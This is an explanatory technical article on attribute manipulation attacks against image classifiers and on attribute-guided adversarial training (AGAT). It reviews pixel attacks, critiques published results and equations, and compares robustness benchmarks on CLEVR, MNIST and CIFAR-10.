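# Attribute-based adversarial training: what it defends against and where it fails

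## What is an attribute manipulation attack?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example labelling a handwritten digit "seven". An attribute manipulation attack makes the classifier err by changing a nameable property of the picture that doesn't affect the correct label, such as by rotating the digit thirty degrees or adding glasses to a face. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) presented an early version of the attack for photographs of faces. In attribute-based adversarial training, the matching defence, the developer edits the training images in the same way, keeps their correct labels, and trains the classifier on them. The attack, the defence and most of the terms used to describe them come from older work on pixel noise.

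### Classifiers, losses and pixel attacks

A neural network classifier turns an image, represented as a list of pixel values $x$, into one score per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016) call these scores logits in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

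The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network, with parameters $\theta$, does on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. It is low when the network assigns high probability to $y$. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in $\theta$ or $x$ increases. Training uses the gradient to adjust $\theta$ so that the loss falls, whereas an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and uses the gradient to adjust $x$ so that the loss rises.

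An attribute manipulation attack produces an adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, defines as an input designed to force a machine learning system to produce erroneous outputs. This definition is too loose to test a defence against, so a tester adds a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and what they may change. A white-box attacker knows the defended network completely, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker has no access to its internals. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses "grey-box" for partial knowledge. For a defended classifier, that often means the attacker has the same network without the defence.

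Pixel attacks are usually limited to the ℓ∞ ball of size ε, which is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The value of ε depends on the pixel scale. If black is 0 and white is 1, a common choice is 8/255, which is barely visible. If black is −1 and white is 1, the same change is 16/255.

Three pixel attacks recur throughout the literature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

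$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The method works because networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so thousands of tiny input changes that all increase the error add up to a large change in the output. With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, it produced error rates of 99.9% for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

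Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α. After each step it clips the image back into the ball, an operation written Π:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find images with much higher loss. This conclusion assumes that PGD takes enough steps of a sensible size.

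The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces the error. It minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image, $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $f$ is the gap between the logit of the class the attacker wants and the highest of the others. The gap term reaches zero once the attack succeeds. The ℓ∞ norm registers only the single largest change, which leaves gradient descent oscillating, so the ℓ∞ version penalises every pixel change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time the search gets under it. The gain over FGSM can be enormous. When Carlini and Wagner aimed for randomly chosen wrong labels on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier of the time, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images and CW on all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accordingly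 warns against testing a defence with FGSM alone, since its inventors never meant it as a strong test.

All three remain reference points. Guo and colleagues begin their 2025 account with FGSM and PGD, and the newer methods they describe mostly change how the steps use the gradient.

### Which attributes count as nuisances

An attribute, unlike pixel noise, is a property of an image that has a name in ordinary language, such as hair colour, smile, rotation or size. A nuisance attribute is one that can change without changing the correct label, so which attributes are nuisances depends on the task. For example, if a classifier names the colour of blocks, shape is a nuisance attribute, and swapping a red cube for a red sphere should leave the output at "red". If the classifier names the shape instead, the same swap changes the correct label, and colour becomes the nuisance attribute.

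An attribute edit can easily change the correct answer by accident. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) describes attacks on a system that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. The attacks altered physical properties of the scene, and many of the successful ones worked mainly by changing the colour of the object in the question. If the question is about colour, enough recolouring makes the system's new answer correct, so the system has made no error. The researchers heavily penalised large edits and inspected the results to check that the original answers were still correct.

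Choosing which attributes to edit is harder for faces, because facial attributes overlap. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) drops "young", "wearing lipstick" and several others from an alternative list of editable attributes because they were labels of the classifiers under attack or overlapped with other attributes. Joshi and colleagues edited age when they attacked a gender classifier, and gender when they attacked an age classifier. But their list for the gender classifier also includes a moustache, which is doubtful as a nuisance attribute because a person who saw only the edited picture might well give a different answer too.

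### Exact and learned attribute editors

To search over attributes, an attacker needs an attribute editor, which is a function $G(x, a)$ that takes an image $x$ and a list of attribute values $a$ and returns the edited image. Papers also call it a generator, a manipulator or a surrogate function. A gradient-based search also requires that gradients can pass through the editor, so that the attacker can calculate how a small change in each attribute value would affect the loss.

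For rotation and scaling, the editor is a geometric transformation, and *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) gives the standard construction. For each pixel of the output, the editor computes which point in the original image to read. To rotate by an angle φ and enlarge by a factor s, it rotates the output coordinates back by φ and divides them by s. The resulting point usually falls between pixels, so the editor blends the nearest ones, giving closer pixels more weight. The blend varies continuously with the coordinates, which vary smoothly with φ and s, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both. Apart from slight blur from the blending and the loss of anything that falls outside the frame, the editor applies exactly the rotation and scaling that the attacker specified.

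There is no formula for adding glasses to a face, so that kind of edit needs a neural network that has learned it from examples. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour et al., 2017) trains an encoder that compresses a photograph into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the photograph from the code and the attribute values. A third network learns to predict the attributes from the code, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. This removes the attributes from the code, so the decoder has to rely on the supplied values, which can then be adjusted like a slider.

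*AttGAN* (2017) no longer requires the code to be free of attributes. Its training instead evaluates the output image, with one loss term for the presence of the requested attribute, one for faithful reconstruction of everything else, and one for realism. More recent editors use StyleGAN, a face generator whose internal code can be shifted in directions that roughly correspond to age or a smile, and diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. SemanticAdv and the diffusion-based attacks use learned editors of this general kind.

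A learned editor only approximates the intended edit. Some attributes tend to occur together in photographs of real people, so using a slider to change one can also change others. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that facial attributes cannot be perfectly decoupled, and report that their multi-attribute Fader Networks were extremely prone to mode collapse, a training failure in which a generator's output loses its variety. When they chained several single-attribute editors, the images were blurrier because each editor rebuilds the whole face and adds its own error. As a result, if the classifier errs on a face with added glasses, it can be unclear whether the cause is the glasses, an unintended change to the skin or jaw, or smearing that no camera would produce.

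### The attack step by step

Joshi and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who has the classifier, its gradients and a ready-trained editor. For each photograph the attack runs a loop:

1. Pass the photograph and the current attribute values through the editor.
2. Pass the edited photograph through the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Send the gradient back through the classifier, then back through the editor, as far as the attribute values.
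4. Adjust the attribute values a little in the direction that favours an error.
5. Stop if the predicted label has changed. Otherwise repeat, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The attacker changes pixels only indirectly, by adjusting between one and six numbers. A pixel attack can adjust 196,608 numbers, because each photograph is 256 pixels square with three colour channels.

The loss is a variant of the one in CW. With $f_i$ for the classifier's score for the original label and $f_t$ for its score for any other, the attacker wants to push down

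$$\max\left(0,\; f_i - \max_{t \neq i} f_t\right)$$

which is zero as soon as another label draws level. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order. That must be a slip, since the loss would then be zero for every correctly classified photograph and the search would have nothing to follow.)

In the supplement to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, the search uses Adam, a common gradient method that adapts its step sizes, with a learning rate of 0.01. It keeps each attribute value between −3 and 3 for Fader Networks and between −1 and 1 for AttGAN. The researchers chose these limits to keep the images valid, but they report no check by human viewers. Fader Networks learn from attributes marked only as absent or present, so a value of 3 probably exaggerates an attribute well beyond any face in the training data.

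### What it did to a gender classifier

Joshi and colleagues trained a small network to classify faces as male or female, using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no attribute labels. They report a clean accuracy (the share of correct answers on unaltered photographs) of 99.7%, but the supplement lists 95.6%, and they don't explain the difference. They then attacked the network using 500 randomly chosen test photographs.

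As a control, they also tried each editor without optimisation, editing every photograph ten times at random and keeping the edit with the highest loss. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, after each kind of search. Lower accuracy means a more damaging attack.

| Editor | Attributes the attacker may change | Optimised attack | Worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, one attribute | eyeglasses | 52.0 | 89.0 |
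| | age | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| | nose shape | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Fader Network, three attributes | eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| | eyeglasses, age, smile | 3.0 | 87.0 |
| Chain of single Fader Networks | eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0 | 55.6 |
| | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0 | 93.0 |
| AttGAN, five attributes | eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4 | 32.8 |
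| AttGAN, six attributes | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4 | 40.4 |

The classifier was almost always right on ordinary photographs, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when the attacker could edit only eyeglasses, and to between 1% and 3% with three attributes. The random edits partly address the worry that artefacts cause these errors. They pass through the same Fader Networks and pick up the same reconstruction errors, yet the classifier stays above 80% in seven of the eight Fader rows, so reconstruction error alone does little harm. This control doesn't settle whether the optimised faces still look natural, because the optimiser may push the sliders to extreme values at which the editor breaks down. Artefacts don't always cause an error, though, since Joshi and colleagues also show badly distorted faces that the classifier still gets right.

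The effect extends beyond gender. Against an age classifier with the same architecture, single-attribute attacks left accuracy between 48% and 70%, and three-attribute attacks left it between 7% and 28%. For street scenes, the supplement shows sample pictures of cars that a classifier mistakes for traffic signs or trucks after an edit to the time of day, but it gives no success rate.

Attacks that manipulate more attributes are generally stronger, and Joshi and colleagues also support this with a theorem and synthetic experiments. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* reports the same pattern for a classifier of facial attractiveness, where an attack using a wider list of 20 attributes succeeded more often and took fewer rounds.

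*Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023), however, describes attribute attacks as causing only a limited decline in performance, not the severe failure that pixel attacks produce, especially when few attributes are available. The experiment on computer-drawn scenes is consistent with this description, but an accuracy of 1% is not. In that experiment, edits to the scene succeeded on 22 of 100 targets within 500 steps, compared with 66 for pixel edits. The damage evidently depends heavily on the editor, how far the attacker may change the attributes, and how well the attacker searches.

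### When the search fails

The AttGAN rows show how much the search matters. With five attributes, the classifier's accuracy was 70.4% under the optimised attack but 32.8% under the worst of ten random edits. For at least 37% of the photographs, then, the optimiser missed an edit within the limits that fooled the classifier. Running only the optimised attack would have made the classifier look fairly robust to these five attributes. A low success rate shows only that one search, with one set of settings, found few adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats it as a standard warning sign when random sampling finds adversarial examples that a more sophisticated attack misses, because it means that attack needs improving.

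The same doubt applies to other rows. Joshi and colleagues credit the eyebrow attribute with a drop of nearly 30 points, though the fall from 70.4% to 39.4% is actually 31. But ten random edits without the eyebrow attribute lowered accuracy more than the optimised attack with it, so much of that drop probably came from a better search the second time. The results for the chained editors are also odd. Both chains include nose shape, which lowered accuracy to 14% on its own, yet the chains lowered it only to 18% and 20%. An attacker could leave a chain's other sliders at neutral and, apart from the effect of blur, do about as well as with the nose editor alone, but the optimiser evidently didn't find those settings.

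It is unclear why the gradient-based search did so poorly on AttGAN. One plausible reason is that the optimiser moves gradually from a single starting point and can get stuck, whereas ten random draws are spread across the permitted range.

### The comparison with pixel attacks

Joshi and colleagues also ran pixel attacks on the gender classifier. For a fair comparison, they limited these attacks to ε = 1.74, the largest pixel change that any of their multi-attribute edits had caused. The classifier's accuracy was 91.6% under FGSM, 26.2% under PGD and 0% under CW. It was 41% under a search over rotations and shifts of the photograph, which is itself an attribute attack with an exact editor. The best multi-attribute attack reduced accuracy to 1%, so they concluded that semantic attacks outperform FGSM and PGD.

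That conclusion does not hold, because an ε of 1.74 is very large on the pixel scale used. The supplement to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* gives pixel values from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so each pixel can change by 87% of the difference between black and white. ε is this large because a dark spectacle frame on pale skin changes a few pixels almost completely, and the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. The pixel attacker can then change every pixel in the picture by up to that amount.

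A perturbation limit this large lets an attacker replace almost all of the original photograph. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that an ε of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, equivalent to 1.0 here, is enough to turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on such images. Guessing between two classes gives about 50% accuracy, so FGSM, at 91.6%, plainly failed as an attack. PGD's 26.2% is below 50%, but accuracy should fall to roughly zero, as it did under CW with the same limit. Any picture whose pixel values all lie between −0.74 and 0.74 is within 1.74 of every possible photograph. The attacker can therefore replace each face with a slightly low-contrast picture of someone of the other gender, and a classifier that labels the new picture correctly will count as wrong.

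So the 26.2% almost certainly reflects a badly tuned PGD rather than the classifier's resistance to pixel changes. In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020), PGD with a large ε drives accuracy to zero even on networks trained to resist it, and the gender classifier had no such training. It is harder to tell what went wrong, because Joshi and colleagues report neither the number of steps nor their size. Steps that are too large can push pixels to the ends of their range, where the gradient from the previous image is no longer useful, and steps that are too small or too few don't use the full change that ε allows.

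## How does training on attribute-perturbed examples work?

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the classifier while it is learning and trains it on the images the attack produces. A weak attack does harm here too, because it produces images the classifier mostly gets right already. *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2020) describes its method, AGAT, as a search for the most damaging attribute edits, but the update rule it gives does something close to the opposite.

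### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that an attacker could cause by altering it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here δ is a change to the pixels, S is the set of changes the attacker may make (for example, the ℓ∞ ball of size ε), and 𝔼 is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If S contains only the zero change, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

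In practice, training alternates between two steps. The developer holds the model parameters θ fixed and runs PGD to find a high-loss version of each image in a batch, then takes an ordinary training step on those versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst-case image. If PGD finds a different image, the training step lowers the loss on that image but may not lower the worst-case loss.

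Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, carried the problem over to attributes by putting an editor where the addition used to be:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta, G(x,a), y)\right]$$

$A$ is the permitted range of attribute values. Pixel noise is the special case $G(x,a) = x + a$, where $a$ has one value for each pixel. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still states the problem this way, with the aim of making the network's prediction the same for every $a$ in the range.

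AGAT's equation 1 is close to this. In the notation used here, it is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{|a_i' - a_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_{a_i'}, y_i)$$

where $a_i$ are the attributes of image $i$ and $x_{a_i'}$ is the same image with attributes $a_i'$ instead. The limit ε now applies to attributes, so it could be thirty degrees of rotation. (The paper calls N the number of attributes, but each term has its own label, so the sum must run over training images.)

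### What a perfect solution would guarantee

If the loss is the cross-entropy, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. When the classifier errs on an image, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss for an image is below 0.69, no permitted edit of that image can make the classifier err. If the average worst-case loss over the training set is 0.01, permitted edits can cause errors on at most 0.01/0.69 of the training images, or about 1.4%. Mądry and colleagues speak of a guarantee because this holds for every attack within the limits, including those not yet invented.

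The guarantee covers only the training images, though, and may not extend to new ones. It is also limited to edits up to ε, so a classifier trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees could fail at 35. It doesn't cover changes that the editor can't make. Robey and colleagues picture the edited versions of an image as a surface with one dimension per attribute, within the space of all possible images. For rotation alone, the surface is a curve, and for a 28-by-28-pixel digit, that curve runs through a space of 784 dimensions. Almost any pixel noise takes the image off the curve, where low loss is no longer guaranteed.

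Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so real classifiers only approximate all this. For pixel changes, Mądry and colleagues found that the losses from many PGD runs clustered together, which is some evidence that the approximation is good. There is less reason for confidence with attributes, because the optimised AttGAN attack did badly compared with ten random edits.

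### Why the training needs an editor

As in the attribute attack, the gradient has to pass through the editor, which supplies the rate at which each pixel changes with each attribute:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'} \cdot \frac{\partial x'}{\partial a}, \qquad x' = G(x,a)$$

Backpropagation through the classifier supplies the first factor. A training photograph labelled "small, rubber" supplies nothing for the second, because the labels come with no function that would redraw the picture as "large, metal". Gokhale and colleagues therefore use a differentiable editor as a stand-in for whatever process really produced the image. They tried three:

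- For CLEVR-Singles, a set of computer-drawn pictures that each show one coloured block, they trained AttGAN to change size, shape, material and position. It takes 13 yes-or-no values, one for each size, shape, material and quadrant of the scene. The classifier's task is to name the colour.
- For MNIST digits they used a spatial transformer with the six entries of a 2 × 3 matrix as its attributes. The matrix covers rotation, shifting and scaling, and it can also slant or stretch the digit.
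- For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used a blur and added noise, with one number for the strength of each. These stand in for a longer list of corruptions, including fog, snow and image compression.

The CLEVR-Singles case is slightly artificial. Gokhale and colleagues rendered the blocks in the 3D program Blender, which could also have made exact edits at about five seconds per image. They treated this option as unavailable because real photographs aren't made with such a program.

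### AGAT's algorithm

Besides its prediction, the classifier outputs features $z$, which are the values in one of its intermediate layers. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Train the classifier on unaltered images for $N_{pre}$ epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set.
2. From then on, stop every $N_{aug}$ epochs to make new images. Draw a sample of $T_{aug}$ training images and record the classifier's prediction $\hat{y}$ and features $z$ for each.
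3. Give each sampled image starting attribute values $a_{gen}$.
4. Edit the image with those values, classify the result, and record the new prediction $y_{gen}$ and features $z_{gen}$.
5. Compute the loss in equation 6 below and update $a_{gen}$ by equation 7. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been $M$ updates.
6. Add the edited images to the training set with their original labels.
7. In the remaining epochs, train on the enlarged set in the ordinary way.

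AGAT keeps the edited images in the training set permanently, so the classifier continues to train on edits generated against an earlier version of it. Mądry and colleagues' method instead generates new attacks for each batch, against the current classifier.

Equation 4 measures how far the edit has moved from the original, in features and in attributes:

$$\ell_{const} = \lambda_1 \|z - z_{gen}\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|a - a_{gen}\|^2 \tag{4}$$

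Equation 5 measures how badly the classifier does on the edited image. It compares the new prediction with the correct label $y$ and also with the prediction for the original image:

$$\ell_{cls} = \ell_{BCE}(y, y_{gen}) + \ell_{BCE}(\hat{y}, y_{gen}) \tag{5}$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy. Equation 6 combines the two measures, with a weight β on distance, and equation 7 updates the attributes with step size μ:

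$$\ell_{AGAT} = \ell_{cls} - \beta\,\ell_{const} \tag{6}$$

$$a_{gen} \leftarrow a_{gen} - \mu \nabla \ell_{AGAT} \tag{7}$$

The published settings were these:

| Setting | CLEVR-Singles | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs in total | 15 | 12 | 150 |
| Pre-training epochs, $N_{pre}$ | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Augmentation interval, $N_{aug}$ | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Images added, $T_{aug}$ (% of training set) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
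| Attribute updates, $M$ | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| β | 0.25 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Classifier's learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Attribute step size, μ | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |

Some of these details can't be right as printed. The main MNIST results exactly match a row that the paper lists elsewhere under an interval of 2, so the interval was probably 2, not 10. The preprint also swaps the two MNIST rates, giving 0.1 for the classifier and 0.0001 for the attributes. In the pseudocode, each epoch after pre-training either makes images or trains on them, so with an interval of 1 the classifier would never train on an edited image. Yet the paper's results for that interval change with the number of images added, so the program that Gokhale and colleagues ran must have differed from the pseudocode.

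The step size for the blocks is also odd, because fifteen plain gradient steps of 0.00005 can move an attribute from 0 to 1 only if its gradient averages more than 1,300. Most of the editing may have come from the starting values in step 3, which the paper doesn't specify, or the real step size may have been larger. Anyone reimplementing AGAT would have to settle such details by experiment.

### One update in numbers

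In this example, a digit has two attributes, rotation and size, measured in steps of 10 degrees and 10%. The original is at (0, 0), and the current edit, rotated by 10 degrees and enlarged by 10%, is at (1, 1). The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose the classifier classifies the original digit correctly and gives the correct label a probability of 0.86 on the edited digit. If we count only the correct label's term, each half of $\ell_{cls}$ is −log 0.86, or 0.15, so $\ell_{cls}$ is 0.30. More rotation would raise $\ell_{cls}$ at a rate of 1.0 per unit, and more enlargement would not change it. Suppose also that the features move as far as the attributes do. Both squared distances are then 1² + 1² = 2, and with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.5$, $\ell_{const}$ is also 2. Its gradient is 2 in each direction.

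With β = 0.25, the gradient of $\ell_{AGAT}$ is 1.0 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for rotation and 0 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.5 for size. Equation 7 subtracts μ times the gradient, so with μ = 0.1 the edit moves to (0.95, 1.05). The digit is now rotated by 9.5 degrees and enlarged by 10.5%. The classification loss falls to about 0.25, and the probability of the correct label rises to 0.88.

AGAT has thus reduced the rotation, the change that made the classifier less confident in the correct label, and increased the enlargement, which had no such effect. A true inner maximisation would instead change the attributes to increase the classification loss. With the same step size, it would move to (1.1, 1), an 11-degree rotation with the size unchanged, and the probability of the correct label would fall to 0.82.

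### The gap between the problem and the update

Lowering $\ell_{cls} - \beta\,\ell_{const}$ favours a low classification loss and a large distance from the original, so AGAT tends to produce images that are far from the originals but still classified correctly. In their abstract, however, Gokhale and colleagues describe a min-max problem in which the inner maximisation generates adversarial perturbations, and equation 1 is that problem.

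The minus sign in equation 7 could be a misprint, since equation 3 of the same paper, which describes ordinary PGD on attributes, also has a minus sign where an attack needs a plus. But the text around equation 7 is consistent with its sign. Gokhale and colleagues write that they "minimize Equation 6" to generate samples, and they explain that $\ell_{cls}$ encourages the edited images to keep the class of the original. The pseudocode has the same sign in both the preprint and the AAAI 2021 version. Higher values of β also gave more extreme edits, whereas maximizing equation 6 would have made a higher β keep the edits closer to the original. The public repository, *AGAT* (2020), doesn't resolve the question, because it lists the training code as "Coming soon!" and offers only trained CIFAR-10 models and a script for testing them.

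The form of equation 6 probably comes from two earlier methods that AGAT uses as baselines. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, also subtract a multiple of the feature distance from the classification loss, but they change pixels and maximize the result. Their search therefore raises the loss while being penalized for moving away from the original. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, considered this penalty too restrictive. They kept it but added a reward for images unlike the training data, measured by how badly an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild those data) reconstructed them. They still maximized the classification loss. AGAT minimizes the same kind of expression, so its distance term rewards moving away from the original.

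Later attribute methods also change attributes to increase the model's loss. In *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack*, the attack adds the gradient of the loss to the attribute values. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) searches for the rotation angle with the highest loss, and treats hue, saturation, brightness and contrast in a similar way.

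| Method | What the search changes | Classification loss | What holds the change back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues | pixels | raised | penalty on feature distance |
| Qiao and colleagues | pixels | raised | the same penalty, partly offset by the reward for unfamiliar images |
| Robey and colleagues | attributes | raised | fixed range of values |
| *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* | attributes and pixel noise | raised | range of attribute values, and ε for the noise |
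| *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* | colour settings and rotation | raised | fixed range of values |
| AGAT | attributes | lowered | the classification loss |

The last row shows another difference from equation 1, whose limit ε does not appear in equation 7. Equation 7 has no clipping step, and the published settings give no value for ε. The push away from the original also grows with distance. On its own, the attribute term in equation 4 multiplies the distance from the original by $1 + 2\mu\beta\lambda_2$ at every update. With the MNIST settings in the AAAI version, that factor is 2, so ten updates would multiply the distance by 1,024 if the classification loss didn't counteract this. With the preprint's μ of 0.0001, ten updates would add about 1%. Because the push depends on distance, the starting values also matter. If $a_{gen}$ starts at the original attributes and the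 editor returns the image unchanged, both distances and their gradients are zero, so the first update only makes the image easier to classify.

AGAT is therefore closer to diverse data augmentation than to worst-case training. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to images that don't maximise the loss, and a low loss on them doesn't guarantee a low loss on the edits that AGAT avoided. The training signal is also weaker than in worst-case training. For cross-entropy after a softmax, the size of the gradient on the correct label's logit is one minus that label's probability, which in the example is 0.12 for AGAT's edit and 0.18 for the maximiser's.

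Diverse augmentation can still help. A digit shifted halfway across the frame is unlike anything in MNIST, and a classifier may learn from it even when it already predicts the right label with fairly high confidence. AGAT did improve accuracy on its own benchmarks, but the search may not have caused those gains. The same number of random edits made with the same editor might have done as well, and Gokhale and colleagues don't report that comparison.

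### What β controls

β sets the exchange rate between distance and the classifier's confidence. If the worked example had used β = 1, the gradients would have been −1 for rotation and −2 for size, and the edit would have moved to (1.1, 1.2). The rotation would have grown even though it raised the loss.

Gokhale and colleagues show that the same thing happens with the blocks. Every training picture contains one object, but during AGAT training AttGAN produced pictures with several. At a suitable β, the objects in a picture shared a colour, so the label "red" was still correct. At a higher β, they had different colours, so no single colour label was correct, and training on such a picture teaches the classifier something false or at best arbitrary.

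The classification loss is supposed to prevent edits that change an image's correct label, but it depends on the predictions of the classifier being trained. A high loss on an edited image can mean that the edit changed the correct label, or that the label still holds and the classifier is wrong. AGAT's update avoids both kinds of image, including the second kind, which adversarial training is meant to find. Truly maximising the loss favours both kinds, so it needs tight limits on the edits. With either method, telling the two cases apart requires a person to look at the images or an editor known to preserve the label.

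### What the defence assumes

Every version of the defence, whether or not it maximises the loss, relies on the developer naming the right attributes. Gokhale and colleagues need no images from the test conditions, but they need to know what kind of change to expect. Training a digit classifier on rotations, shifts and scaling does not prepare it for a coloured background.

The training also assumes that the editor changes attributes faithfully. Robey and colleagues found that better editors led to more robust classifiers, as one would expect if a classifier learns to tolerate whatever changes the editor actually makes. Faithful editing was hard for AGAT's AttGAN because it learned only from the training pictures. In one experiment, all the small blocks in those pictures were in the northwest, all the medium ones in the northeast and all the large ones in the southeast, so the editor had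 no examples of how to change a block's size without also moving it.

Finally, the edit must not change the correct label. Robey and colleagues give rotation through a full circle as an example of a known editor, which is harmless for many objects, but half a turn makes a six into a nine. Gokhale and colleagues avoid this problem by testing rotations of up to 45 degrees on their main digit benchmark and up to 60 degrees in a further test, though their shifts of up to 12 pixels can push part of a digit out of a 28-pixel frame. If the permitted range includes half a turn, a true maximisation will keep finding mislabelled examples, because a good classifier has a very high loss on a nine labelled "six".

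## How much does it help with the changes it was trained for?

AGAT beat the plain classifier (the same network without a defence) by 5 to 20 percentage points on all three of its benchmarks, none of which includes an attacker. On the digits, nearly all of the improvement comes from a single kind of change.

### Blocks in unfamiliar places

For the colour task on CLEVR-Singles, Gokhale and colleagues held back certain combinations of the other attributes for testing. In one split, each block size appears in its own quadrant of the scene during training and in a different quadrant during testing. In the other, which they call "material and position", every training block is in the northern half and every test block is in the southern half. The name is misleading because rubber and metal blocks appear in both halves, so only the position is new.

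| Training | Accuracy on familiar combinations (%) | New size and position (%) | New position, either material (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.81 | 89.92 | 59.90 |
| Volpi and colleagues (pixel changes) | 99.94 | 93.69 | 65.03 |
| Qiao and colleagues (pixel changes) | 99.96 | 94.52 | 65.50 |
| AGAT | 99.97 | 95.22 | 69.49 |

The second split is probably harder because all of its test blocks are in quadrants that were empty during training, while in the first split only the large blocks are. The classifier ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each region of the picture, so the weights for the southern half were never trained on a block.

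AGAT gained 9.6 points on the harder split, compared with 5.6 for training with pixel changes alone, but it still misnamed the colour of three in ten blocks. The editor, AttGAN, may be part of the reason. It had no examples of a block in the southern half either, so it is unlikely to have learned to put one there.

### Shifted digits

For the digit benchmark, Gokhale and colleagues randomly rotated the MNIST test images by up to 45 degrees, shifted them by up to 10 pixels and scaled them by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They compared AGAT with the two pixel methods and with "perturbation sets", a method that trains a generator on examples of the transformations.

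| Training | Rotation (%) | Shift (%) | Scaling (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.44 | 27.67 | 95.76 | 21.91 |
| Volpi and colleagues | 86.08 | 29.09 | 97.89 | 23.10 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 87.37 | 29.25 | 98.32 | 22.68 |
| Perturbation sets | 87.86 | 45.36 | 96.00 | 39.38 |
| AGAT | 84.93 | 52.95 | 96.11 | 41.43 |

AGAT nearly doubled accuracy on the combined test, mostly because it did better on shifted images. Accuracy on rotated images rose by only half a percentage point, and all three rival methods did better on them. When Gokhale and colleagues raised the number of edited images added from 30% to 70% of the training set and generated them more often, accuracy reached 62.76% on shifts and 51.13% on the combined test, but accuracy on rotation stayed between 83.80% and 86.35% in every setting they tried.

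AGAT's result is weak for a classifier whose developer knew to expect rotations. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated and shifted MNIST training digits at random. Accuracy on randomly rotated test digits rose from 95.68% to 99.34%, which removes about 85% of the errors. AGAT removed about 3% of them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Engstrom and colleagues rotated digits by at most 30 degrees and used a different network, but the gap is very large.

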